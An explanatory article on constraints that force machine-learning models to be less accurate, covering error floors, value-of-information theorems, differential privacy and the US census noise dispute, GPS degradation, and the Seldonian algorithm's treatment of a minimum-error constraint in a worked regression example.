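# Constraints that require a machine-learning model to be less accurate

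## What does it mean to require a model to be less accurate?

A predictive model is a program that uses information about a case to guess something unknown, such as the price of a house or whether a scan shows a tumour. Developers nearly always want the guesses to be as good as possible, and when a customer or regulator sets a requirement for a model's errors, it is nearly always a maximum. A few requirements instead force a model to be less accurate. Some set a minimum amount of error. Others limit something else, such as a difference in treatment between groups of people, and only less accurate models can meet that limit.

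Such requirements raise three questions: why they are so rare, how to specify a minimum error and test whether a model meets it, and how the requirement conflicts with training, which rewards accuracy. The answers depend on a few definitions, most of them from mathematical optimisation.

### Error and training

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A straight line that predicts Y from X has two, an intercept and a slope, while a large neural network has billions. The usual symbol for the collection is θ.

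To compare one θ with another, developers need a measure of error. For a classifier, which sorts cases into categories, the simplest measure is the share of cases it gets wrong, so an error of 15% means an accuracy of 85%. For a model that predicts a quantity, the standard measure is mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. If a model predicts 3 and 5 when the true values are 4 and 5, the squared differences are 1 and 0, and the MSE is 0.5.

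The expected error, L(θ), is the average error over all the cases the model might meet, including future ones. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* that a learning algorithm never has the true MSE of any candidate model, only an estimate of it from a sample of data. The two can differ greatly, because a model can memorise its training examples, have zero error on them and still do badly on everything else. A requirement on error therefore has to apply to L(θ) rather than to the error on the training data.

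Training is a search for a θ with low L(θ). The primary objective is the quantity that the search is meant to improve, which here is usually prediction accuracy.

### Constraints

A constraint is a condition that the chosen model must satisfy. Its standard form is g(θ) ≤ 0, where g is positive if the model violates the constraint and zero or negative if it satisfies it. In the framework of Thomas and colleagues, g measures an undesirable behaviour that the user has specified. The values of θ that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set, and training becomes a search for the lowest L(θ) in that set.

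*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, describes constraints as requirements to satisfy, not quantities to optimise. Its examples are safety levels, fairness limits and caps on model size. A model that breaks a constraint is inadmissible however well it does on the objective, and it gains nothing from meeting the constraint with room to spare. If an app has to fit into one gigabyte of memory, for example, using half a gigabyte satisfies the constraint no better than using the full gigabyte.

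A constraint is binding when the best unconstrained model would violate it, which changes the solution. Many constraints are not binding. For example, if the most accurate model needs 0.6 gigabytes, the one-gigabyte limit excludes only less accurate models.

### Ceilings and floors

An error ceiling requires a model's error to be at most a stated value c, written L(θ) ≤ c, or L(θ) − c ≤ 0 in standard form. An error floor requires the error to be at least c, written L(θ) ≥ c, or c − L(θ) ≤ 0 in standard form. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C*, a lesson for a software library that trains models under constraints, applies both to a small regression problem, where the mean squared error must lie between 1.25 and 2.0.

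The two differ by a sign when written down, but they act on training quite differently. The reason is easier to see in a picture where each combination of intercept and slope for the straight line is a point on a flat map, and the height of the ground above that point is the line's MSE. The ground forms a bowl, and training moves downhill to the bottom.

A ceiling on error works as a standard for accepting a model. It doesn't move the search to a different model, as long as the error it limits is also the error that training minimises. If the lowest achievable error is below the ceiling, the best model is still available and training ends where it would have ended anyway. If the lowest achievable error is above the ceiling, no model qualifies.

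A floor of c on the mean squared error (MSE) rules out every model with a lower error. Training still minimizes the error, so the best permitted models are those with an MSE of exactly c. There are many of them. For example, a line that is too high by a constant amount can have the same MSE as one whose slope is too shallow, and both are equally good under the objective and the floor. A floor on the average error therefore determines how wrong the model must be, but not what it will be wrong about.

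### Irreducible error

Whether a floor binds depends on how accurate the model could have been without it. Even the best possible predictor makes mistakes when its information does not determine the answer. If 90% of the patients with a given set of test results have a disease, the best guess for such a patient is "ill", which is wrong 10% of the time however much the model is trained.

The irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor, given the information it receives. In classification it is called the Bayes error, which Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define as the lowest expected error that any classifier could achieve. If there are two categories and p(x) is the probability of the first given the information x, the best guess is the likelier category. That guess is wrong with a probability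 equal to the smaller of p(x) and 1 − p(x), and the Bayes error is the average of that smaller number over all cases. It is zero when the information separates the categories completely. Ishida and colleagues expect it to be higher for medical images than for ordinary photographs, since even trained medical staff can disagree about the right label.

Suppose the best possible classifier for some task errs on 10% of cases. A 5% floor on the error rate then has no effect, since every possible classifier already satisfies it. A floor of 15% binds, because it excludes the best classifier and every other classifier with an error rate below 15%. Whether a floor binds also depends on which models a developer can use. If the best straight-line classifier errs on 12% of cases, a floor of 11% has no effect on a developer who uses only straight lines, but it would bind for someone with a more flexible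 model that could get below 11%.

The 10% figure also depends on the information the classifier receives. If the hospital adds a blood test and the best possible error drops to 3%, the 5% floor starts to bind even though it hasn't changed.

In practice the irreducible error has to be estimated. Ishida and colleagues do this without training a model. For each case they collect the probabilities of the two classes, for instance from the votes of many human labellers, and then they average the smaller probability across cases. If the probabilities are exactly right, their bound implies that an estimate from 10,000 cases falls within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. But probabilities from people are seldom exactly right. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) tested underconfident labels, whose probabilities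 are too close to fifty-fifty. This makes the smaller probability too big, so the estimates came out far too high. Correcting the labels statistically mostly fixed this, but on a set of clothing images one variant of the correction put the best possible error well above the error that an ordinary trained network had already achieved, so that estimate must have been too high.

For someone who sets a floor, an overestimate is more of a problem than an underestimate. If the true figure is 10% and the estimate is 18%, a floor of 15% appears to have no effect when it actually binds.

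### Three kinds of requirement

A direct floor on overall error sets how wrong the output must be on the whole. The location setting on an Android phone is an everyday example, although the phone need not use machine learning to compute its position. A user can let an app have the phone's precise position or only an approximate one. According to Android Developers' *Request location permissions*, the precise estimate is usually accurate to within about 50 metres, and the approximate one to within about 3 square kilometres. The phone usually has a better estimate than the approximate one it gives the app, and documentation from the Android Open Source Project says that the system "artificially degrades accuracy" for apps with only the coarser permission. A code comment in the e Foundation's version of Android describes the relevant setting as "Best location accuracy allowed for coarse applications".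 The code moves positions to a grid, so the floor applies to the typical error, and a person who happens to stand on a grid point may still get an accurate reading.

A floor in metres also does not guarantee privacy, because three square kilometres hold thousands of people in a city but may hold only one farm in the countryside. Android Authority's *Android 16 fixes a big privacy flaw in its 'approximate' location setting* (2025) reported that Google had added support for coarser estimates where few people live, but could not confirm that the feature was in use.

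An implied floor is a minimum error that follows from a limit on something else. The rule for car speedometers creates one. Under *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), a vehicle standard from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, a speedometer may never show less than the true speed, and at the test speeds it may show up to 10% plus 4 km/h more. At a true 80 km/h, any reading from 80 to 92 passes. The rule contains no direct floor, because a reading of exactly 80 is legal. But if a manufacturer's speedometers vary by 2 km/h either way, the manufacturer can keep all of them from reading low only by setting them about 2 km/h high. The average error is then about 2 km/h, whereas a symmetric rule would have allowed an average near zero. The same regulation sets an ordinary error ceiling for the odometer, which may be off by 4% in either direction.

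In machine learning, limits on the gap between groups and limits on the leakage of private data can require a model to be less accurate. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, explains why in terms of sets of models. The models that satisfy a limit are a subset of all the models, and the lowest error in a subset cannot be lower than the lowest error in the whole. The implied floor is the lowest error in the subset. If the best model overall errs on 10% of cases and the best model that satisfies the limit errs on 12%, the implied floor is 12% and the limit reduces accuracy by two percentage points. But often many models are about equally accurate and differ in other respects, and if one of the accurate ones already satisfies the limit, the implied floor is no higher than the error the developer would have had anyway. Fazelpour therefore calls it a mistake to assume in advance that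 a limit will reduce accuracy. Whether it does depends on the data and the particular limit.

The remaining kind of floor applies only to one subject or one group of users. Until May 2000, the US Department of Defense imposed one on the satellite navigation system GPS. According to a navigation text on O'Reilly, the department's Selective Availability policy degraded the signal so that non-military receivers were accurate only to 100 metres horizontally and 156 metres vertically. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, a US government notice, predicted that civilian accuracy would improve from within 100 metres to within 20 once the policy ended. This kind of floor differs from a direct one because the system must still perform well for other subjects or users. The line between them is not perfectly sharp, since Android also gives some apps a more accurate position than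 others.

For a language model, the restricted part is more often a subject, such as the production of dangerous pathogens. The requirement is then L_A(θ) ≥ c, where L_A is the error on questions about subject A, normally together with a ceiling on the error for everything else. This minimum error can be high while barely changing the overall error. Suppose a model errs on 10% of questions, both overall and on the restricted subject, and 1% of the questions concern that subject. If its error on those rises to 75%, the rate expected from guessing on four-choice questions, the overall error rises only from 10% to 10.65%. Evaluators therefore have to test the subject separately to check whether the model meets the requirement.

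### What does not count

Many models are less accurate than they could be, even though nothing requires it. A company with a small budget, for example, may stop training early and accept an error of 12% where 10% was possible. If the company found more money or a cheaper method, it would reduce the error, and no rule would prevent it.

A simpler model chosen for readability is harder to classify. A bank may give up some accuracy to use a short scoring table that its staff can check instead of a neural network that they cannot. Fazelpour treats readability, like fairness, as a constraint that shrinks the set of available models, and the inequality about subsets applies to both. But readability limits only the model's form, so if someone found a short table that reproduced the network's predictions exactly, the bank could use it and lose no accuracy. A limit on the gap between groups applies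 to the predictions themselves, so if the most accurate predictions break it, rewriting the model will not help. Here, "implied floor" refers only to limits on predictions. This convention keeps the term from covering every design choice that reduces accuracy.

Declining to answer does not count as being less accurate either. A model that refuses a question has made no prediction, so there is nothing to compare with the truth. Refusals can even lower the measured error rate. If a classifier that gets 10 of 100 cases wrong is allowed to decline 20 cases, including 6 of those 10, it errs on 4 of the 80 it answers, or 5%. By that measure it has become more accurate, although its users get fewer answers.

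## Why do so few requirements set a minimum error, and which ones do?

Most people who use predictions would gain nothing from a rule that made those predictions less accurate. They can ignore a prediction they don't need, so a more accurate one gives them an extra option without taking any away. Decision theorists have proved this under certain assumptions, and exceptions can arise where those assumptions fail.

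### The value of free information

Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.4, the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella is 1, and the inconvenience of getting wet is 4. Without a forecast, leaving the umbrella at home means an average inconvenience of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Carrying it means an inconvenience of 1, so carrying it is better.

The walker now also gets a free forecast that is right 70% of the time, on rainy and dry days alike. It predicts rain on 46% of all days (28% that turn out rainy and 18% that stay dry), and the walker carries the umbrella on those days. The walker leaves it at home on the other 54%, and gets wet on 12% of all days. The expected loss is 0.46 × 1 + 0.12 × 4 = 0.94. It falls to 0.58 with a forecast that is right 90% of the time, and to 0.40 with a perfect one.

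A poor forecast does no harm either, provided the walker knows how poor it is. If the forecast is right only 60% of the time, the chance of rain after a "dry" forecast is still 31%, and the umbrella is worth carrying whenever that chance is above 25%. The walker therefore carries it every day, and the average loss is 1.00, as before. Trusting the forecast blindly would raise the average loss to 1.12.

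I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good showed that a coherent decision-maker always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had come close to it in 1931. The proof is short. For each possible result e of an observation, let U(a | e) be the expected utility of act a given that result. Someone who sees e can pick the best act for e, which does at least as well as the act they would have picked without looking. Averaging over the possible results gives

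Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ U(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · U(a | e).

The left side is the value of looking first, and the right side is the value of deciding at once. They are equal only if no possible result would improve the decision.

David Blackwell's theorem of 1951 is about comparing two sources of information. If someone takes the 90% forecast and reverses one report in four at random, the new forecast is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, so it is the 70% forecast from the example. Economists call the new forecast a garbling of the original. Blackwell showed that one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. A user who wanted the 70% forecast could make it from the 90% one, but nobody can make the 90% forecast from the 70% one. A floor therefore removes accuracy that users could have discarded themselves.

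### What a floor leaves open

A minimum average error does not determine which mistakes a model makes, so it is a crude tool even for someone with a good reason to want less accuracy. A forecast, for example, can be right 70% of the time in several ways. If it never misses rain but gives a false alarm on half of all dry days, the walker's expected loss is 0.70. If it never gives a false alarm but misses three rainy days out of four, the walker does best to ignore it and has an expected loss of 1.00. If it errs at the same rate on rainy and dry days, the expected loss is 0.94. A rule that requires an error rate of at least 30% permits all three forecasts, although the first is quite useful to the walker and the second is worthless.

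A developer can also meet a minimum error requirement by adding noise that serves no purpose. If a hospital classifier errs on 3% of patients and a rule requires at least 5%, the developer can comply by reversing the answers for about 2.1% of patients, or roughly one in 47, chosen at random. Some of those patients would get the wrong treatment, and it's hard to see who would benefit.

People who worry about an accurate model can usually say what harm they fear, and a rule can limit that harm directly. If they fear that insurers will use the hospital's predictions to turn sick people away, a rule can forbid insurers to use them and leave the doctors with the accurate version. Unlike a binding minimum error, a direct limit does not always reduce accuracy.

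These reasons are consistent with laws on automated predictions, which mostly demand accuracy. A minimum error could still be justified in some cases, because Good's proof applies only under certain conditions.

### Where the proof stops applying

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions for Good's theorem. The act a person chooses must not change the probabilities of the states they are uncertain about, just as carrying an umbrella does not change the weather. The person must also be dynamically consistent, meaning they will later carry out the plan that now seems best to them. A third, technical condition excludes some unusual ways of assigning probabilities. A blog post, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim.

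The proof also concerns one person's decision, with nobody else reacting to the information. *Freemium Model for Information Provision* (2026) shows that a second party can make a large difference. In its model, a seller gives away some information and charges for the rest, and the free part can never benefit both sides. The buyer's expected loss before any further purchase is at least as large as the seller's expected gain in revenue. In one of the paper's examples, the buyer arguably can't avoid this loss by refusing the free information, because the seller can present it directly to a judge.

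For predictive models, the most developed case of this kind is one where a hostile party can read the same answers as everyone else.

### Answers that an adversary can combine

A statistics agency publishes counts so that people can plan schools or study poverty, but someone could also use them to learn about a neighbour. If one table gives the number of people in a building who have an illness, and another gives the number among everyone in the building except Ann, subtracting the second from the first reveals whether Ann is ill, even though neither table is about her.

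Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how much such an attack can recover when the answers contain errors. In their model, a database has one secret entry, 0 or 1, for each person, and anyone may ask how many people in a chosen group have a 1. If every answer is wrong by at most E, an attacker who has the answers for all possible groups can look for any database that fits them all to within E. For the group of people whom that database wrongly marks as 1, its count and the true count differ by the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the published answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to the people wrongly marked as 0, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 9,960 entries right.

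No one could ask about every group that can be drawn from 10,000 people, since there are 2^10,000. But Dinur and Nissim also considered an attacker with realistic computing power. According to *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020), such an attacker can rebuild most of a database of n people with about n log² n questions if the errors stay below the order of √n. For a million people, √n is 1,000.

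This comes close to a proof that some error is necessary. An agency that answers unlimited questions needs errors of at least that order, or an attacker can recover nearly everything. Answering fewer questions reduces the error needed. According to Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of people, the noise can be smaller than the data's sampling error. The theory also has limits when applied to real databases. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same published statistics, so an attacker can't always tell which one is true.

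### Differential privacy

Turning the reconstruction result into a minimum error would not guarantee privacy. If a rule required every published count to be wrong by 10 on average, an agency could comply by adding exactly 10 to every count. Subtracting one count from another would then remove the 10 and reveal Ann's illness as before. In 2000, Agrawal and Srikant proposed measuring privacy by the size of the noise. According to Dwork and colleagues, Agrawal and Aggarwal showed the following year that this measure ignored what an attacker could infer from knowing how the values are distributed.

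Differential privacy limits the leak itself. Let M be a method that takes a database and publishes something partly random. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) ∈ S).

Whoever sets the policy chooses ε, the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a person's record can raise the probability of any output by at most about 10.5%. People can still learn about the population. If a study finds that smokers often get lung disease, a reader who knows that Alice smokes can conclude that she is at risk, whether or not she took part in the study.

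The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to achieve this for a number. It computes the true answer and adds a random amount y, positive or negative, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε|y|/s), where s is the sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the answer. For a count, s is 1. If Alice's record changes the true count by 1, the probability density of any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

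The expected absolute error of the published count is 1/ε, which is 1 person at ε = 1 and 10 people at ε = 0.1. The mean squared error is 2/ε², or 200 at ε = 0.1. Neither figure depends on the size of the population. An error of 10 is 5% of a village of 200 people and 0.0005% of a city of two million, so nearly all of the loss in relative accuracy is in statistics about small groups.

The error also grows with the number of answers, because privacy losses add up. Suppose an agency wants a total ε of 0.1 for 100 counts, and Alice might appear in all of them. If it divides the total equally, each count gets an ε of 0.001 and has an expected error of 1,000 people. If the counts are for separate towns and Alice can live in only one, each count can use the full 0.1 and have an expected error of 10 people.

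Differential privacy sets a minimum error indirectly. It limits what a reader can learn about one person, and the error this requires depends on the question and on how many other questions the agency answers.

### Noise in the US census

The 2020 US census did this on a national scale. Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes the method the Bureau used for the redistricting data, the detailed figures states use to draw voting districts. The algorithm adds noise to counts using a variant of differential privacy, then makes the noisy counts consistent and produces an artificial record for each person and housing unit. The Bureau makes the published tables from those records.

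*Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) lists the figures that the census published without added noise: the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and main type of occupied group quarters, such as dormitories and prisons, in each block. The number of seats each state has in Congress depends on the state totals, so the noise could not affect it.

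Even with a fixed total privacy loss, the Bureau had to decide how to divide it between large and small areas, which affected where the errors would fall. *Census TopDown* (2022) studied this effect using reconstructed records for Texas and a simplified version of the algorithm. Its results suggest that giving the smallest areas a large share of the total is most accurate for small districts. For larger districts, emphasizing census tracts, which are groups of blocks, was most accurate.

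The Bureau's case for the noise rested partly on an attack its own researchers had carried out on the 2010 census. They claimed that they had rebuilt individual records from the published tables and could identify 179 million people, about 58% of the population, by matching those records with an accurate outside file. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables and that different ones attach different identities to the records. He argued that the claim of confirmed identifications fails without evidence that most of these reconstructions agree. This is a serious objection to the 58% figure but a weaker one to the need for protection, because an attacker can identify someone with unusual characteristics in a small block without a unique reconstruction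 of the whole country.

Outsiders had trouble settling the dispute because the true records are secret. Researchers, most of them from the Bureau, published the work as *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), with a public archive for replication. Bureau policy allowed the journal's editor and referees to check the calculations on the confidential data.

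MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), an NPR report, says that early tests led many people who relied on the figures to fear that the redistricting data would be unusable. Bureau officials replied that faster computers, voter lists and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method but did not stop it, and states drew their maps from the noisy data.

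The dispute returned in 2025. In October, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana claimed that the noise had given Democrats extra seats in Congress. Steven Ruggles, who runs a large population database at the University of Minnesota, answered that the adjustments were far too small to affect the distribution of seats, according to Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*. The state totals were exact, which refutes the claim more directly. America First Legal, a conservative law group, also sued over the method that year. A three-judge court ruled that it had sued too late, but MTPR reports that the group's refiled case against another statistical technique continues.

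On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) barred the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from using "noise infusion" in any statistical product. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding or merging groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that Census Bureau leaders read the ban as covering formally private methods, record swapping and most synthetic data. The Bureau may still use random rounding and random subsampling.

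Under the order, accuracy is the department's primary objective, but coarsening also makes statistics less accurate. Rounding to the nearest 10 can change a count by up to 5, and a merged table gives no separate figures for the groups it combines. Rounding errors have a fixed maximum, and according to the study of European statistics, the reconstruction theorem covers any type of error with a sufficiently small maximum. An agency that publishes enough rounded counts is therefore vulnerable to reconstruction in principle. If it can't use larger or unbounded noise, it can only protect the data by publishing less.

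Many data users expect this. Five organisations jointly objected in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the result would be less privacy, less usable data, or both. John Abowd, who led the 2020 system as the Bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening was guaranteed to drastically reduce detail and would probably make the data unusable for most political mapmakers. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that officials conceded in August that the ban would make some data impossible to publish.

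In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Census Bureau defends the change, saying that noise had caused concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. It accepts that the new methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups. It will not change data it has already published, including the 2020 census. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to move the American Community Survey, its large annual survey, fully to the new methods by 2029. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reported in November 2026 that the survey's first data for 2025 had come out six weeks late, and that the next release, normally due in December, had no date.

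### A signal open to an enemy

Under a policy called Selective Availability, the US kept civilian GPS accurate only to about 100 metres because anyone with a receiver can use the civilian signal, including an enemy who wants to guide a missile. The satellites broadcast slightly wrong times, and military receivers had keys to remove the error. A receiver calculates its distance from a satellite using the time the signal takes to arrive. The signal travels 30 metres in a tenth of a microsecond, so very small timing errors were enough to make civilian positions inaccurate.

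For a ship's navigator this was a pure loss, as Good's theorem implies. The justification was that the Department of Defense could not give the navigator an accurate public signal without also giving it to an enemy. But the policy had the same weakness as adding 10 to every count. Receivers near one another had almost the same error, so a fixed station at a known position could measure it and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships while the Department of Defense was still degrading the signal.

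When President Clinton ended the policy in 2000, he said the military had shown it could deny GPS signals in a particular region when national security required it. Once the military could block an enemy's reception locally, it had much less reason to impose an error on civilian users worldwide.

### Information that destroys insurance

Accurate information can also do harm when nobody is hostile, a problem the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971. Suppose two farmers live in different valleys, and a flood will destroy one of their harvests, with each equally likely to be lost. Each harvest is worth 100. Both farmers dislike risk, and the utility of an income is its square root, so doubling a farmer's income less than doubles its utility. If they agree in advance to share whatever survives, each gets 50 for certain and a utility of 7.07. Without the agreement, each has an equal chance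 of getting 100 or nothing, which gives an expected utility of 5.

Now suppose a perfect flood forecast appears before they sign. The farmer in the safe valley no longer has any reason to share, and the other has nothing to offer in return. The forecast therefore lowers what each farmer could expect beforehand from 7.07 to 5. Neither would gain by ignoring the forecast, because the other would still act on it.

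A less accurate forecast does less damage. If it is right 70% of the time, the farmers can still agree that the one in the apparently safer valley gets 70% of the surviving harvest and the other gets 30%. The table compares their expected utility with the walker's expected cost for forecasts of the same accuracy.

| Forecast accuracy | Walker's expected cost | Each farmer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
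| 50% | 1.00 | 7.07 |
| 70% | 0.94 | 6.92 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 6.32 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 5.00 |

In this example, a more accurate forecast helps the walker but hurts the farmers. Requiring a minimum forecast error would make both farmers better off, which the general argument seemed to rule out.

The example depends on the farmers being unable to do anything else with the forecast. If they could harvest early or build a barrier, a good forecast might be worth more than the insurance it destroys. The farmers also lose nothing if they sign before the forecast appears. Genetic tests create a similar problem for health insurance, but US law restricts the insurer instead of the test. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers to use genetic information to decide who gets cover or what they pay. Patients and doctors can still use accurate tests, and healthy and sick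 people can still share the risk.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Good's proof assumes that the walker's decision does not affect the rain, but many predictions are about outcomes that people change by responding to the prediction. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* notes that more information can reduce expected utility when actions change the probabilities of states.

Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either of two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. An app detects that the north road is almost empty and predicts 11 minutes. All the drivers believe it and take the north road, which then takes 20 minutes. If the app had instead given each driver a random recommendation, about 500 would have taken each road and the trip would have taken about 15 minutes. The original prediction was nine minutes too low because it left out its own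 effect on drivers, so this example doesn't show that deliberate error helps. A prediction of 15 minutes on both roads would be correct if the drivers split evenly, and then no driver could save time by switching.

It is harder to help people by correcting a harmful prediction when that prediction makes itself true. Suppose a trusted model predicts that a sound bank will fail, so customers withdraw their money and the bank runs out of cash. If the model had predicted that the bank would survive, customers would have left their money there and the bank would have survived. Both predictions have zero error, so a minimum error would rule out both or neither. The developer has to use something other than accuracy to decide which outcome to bring about.

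## How is a minimum error written down and tested?

The regression problem in Seldonian ML's tutorial is small enough to check by hand. The model is a straight line that predicts a number Y from a number X. Y is X plus noise, and X and the noise are drawn separately from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Training minimises the mean squared error (MSE) under two constraints, each of which must hold with a probability of at least 0.9: the MSE must be at most 2.0, and it must be at least 1.25.

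The second constraint, which the tutorial calls "contrived", stands in for the many safety and fairness constraints that conflict with the primary objective. *Simple Problem*, part of a University of Massachusetts tutorial on the same example, gives a similar reason for the design: the line with the lowest MSE violates the second constraint, so the example tests whether an algorithm can handle such a conflict.

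### The permitted lines

Let a be the intercept, b the slope and N the noise. The prediction is a + bX and the true value is X + N, so the error is (1 − b)X + N − a. X and N are independent and both average zero. In the average of the squared error, the products of different terms therefore vanish and only the squares remain:

MSE = 1 + (b − 1)² + a².

The 1 is the variance of the noise, which is irreducible error because no model that receives only X can predict N. The other two terms add up to the squared distance from the best line, which has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, on the map of intercepts and slopes. The permitted lines have an MSE between 1.25 and 2.0, so they form a ring around the best line with an inner radius of 0.5 and an outer radius of 1.

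The lines on the inner circle differ in where their errors fall. A line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.5 predicts half a unit too high for everyone, so its expected squared error is 1.25 at every value of X. A line with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0 has an expected squared error of 1 + 0.25X², which is 3.25 when X is 3 and 1.0, the lowest any model could achieve, when X is 0. Both lines meet the floor, but the second gives people near the average nearly the best possible predictions.

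Two permitted lines can also average to a forbidden one. With an intercept of 0, slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 both give an MSE of 1.25, but their average is a slope of 1, which gives the lowest MSE and is forbidden by the floor. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight path between any two of its members. The ceiling alone permits a full disc, which is convex, but the floor cuts a hole in the middle, so the permitted set is no longer convex. According to Thomas and colleagues, data-driven robust optimisation, another way to guarantee constraints with high probability, works only for convex constraints, so it can't be used here.

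### What the 90% refers to

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a framework without that restriction and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

for every constraint g. D is the whole set of training data, alg(D) is the model that the algorithm returns for those data, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a violation. In the regression problem, g is 1.25 − MSE for the floor and MSE − 2.0 for the ceiling, and δ is 0.1 for each.

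The 90% chance of meeting the floor describes the algorithm's results across random draws of data, since any one finished line either meets the floor or doesn't. If developers drew 1,000 separate data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100 of the runs should return a line with an MSE below 1.25.

The algorithm may also return "No Solution Found" when the data don't support any model strongly enough, and the framework counts that result as satisfying every constraint. The 10% is therefore a share of all runs, including those that return no model. An algorithm that returned a model in only 5% of its runs would meet the guarantee even if every one of those models violated the floor. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is trivially Seldonian. Anyone who relies on the guarantee should also check how often the algorithm returns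 a model.

Each of the two constraints has its own guarantee, with a 10% risk of failure. UMass concludes that both hold together with a probability of at least 0.8, since the two risks could add up. For an algorithm that tests one proposed line on fresh data, the probability is actually at least 0.9. A line's error cannot be both below the floor and above the ceiling, so a bad line breaks only one limit, and only the test for that limit has to reject it.

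### From data to a line

The algorithm in UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* first splits the data into candidate data and safety data. It uses the candidate data to choose a single line, the candidate, then tests that line on the safety data. It returns the line if it passes and "No Solution Found" otherwise. UMass' *Safety Test* puts 40% of the points in the candidate data and 60% in the safety data, and calls this choice arbitrary.

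The safety test is easiest to explain first, because the choice of candidate depends on it. Suppose there are n safety points. The algorithm computes the line's squared error on each, then their average m and their standard deviation s. The sample average differs from the true MSE by chance, so the algorithm allows a margin for that:

w = t · s/√n.

Here t is the 90th percentile of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for large n. The upper bound on the floor constraint is 1.25 − m + w, and the upper bound on the ceiling constraint is m − 2.0 + w. The line passes if both are zero or less, which means its MSE on the safety data has to be at least 1.25 + w and at most 2.0 − w.

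The algorithm chooses as its candidate the line with the lowest MSE on the candidate data among those likely to pass the test. It predicts each line's test result from the candidate data, using the size of the safety set to calculate the margin. This prediction tends to be too optimistic when the constraint conflicts with the objective. The search moves towards the most accurate line that still seems acceptable, so it ends at one that barely seems to pass, often only because of chance features of the candidate data. The algorithm therefore doubles the margin in the prediction, a fix that UMass calls a "hack".

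The code in UMass' *Candidate Selection* starts the search at the ordinary least-squares line, which has the lowest MSE on the candidate data. That line is normally in the hole of the ring. Every line that seems likely to fail gets a score of −100,000, minus the amount by which it misses the constraints. The large penalty ensures that any acceptable line scores higher than any unacceptable one, and subtracting the size of the miss guides the search out of the hole.

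The guarantee depends on the split. Someone who searches thousands of lines on one sample will probably find some whose errors happen to look large enough there, and those lines would pass a test on the same sample. The search does not use the safety data, and as long as the candidate line does not depend on them, the test is valid however the algorithm found that line.

The margin is approximate because Student's t-distribution is exact when the sample average is normally distributed, and the average of squared errors is only roughly normal, since a few of them are very large. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an assumption quasi-Seldonian. In this problem, the approximation makes the test of the floor more cautious. Some very large errors in a sample raise both m and s, so the margin widens when the line's error appears to be well above the floor. With 600 safety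 points, and using a standard correction for skewness, the chance of wrongly passing a line is about 8.5% if its error is right at the floor and about 11.5% if it is right at the ceiling.

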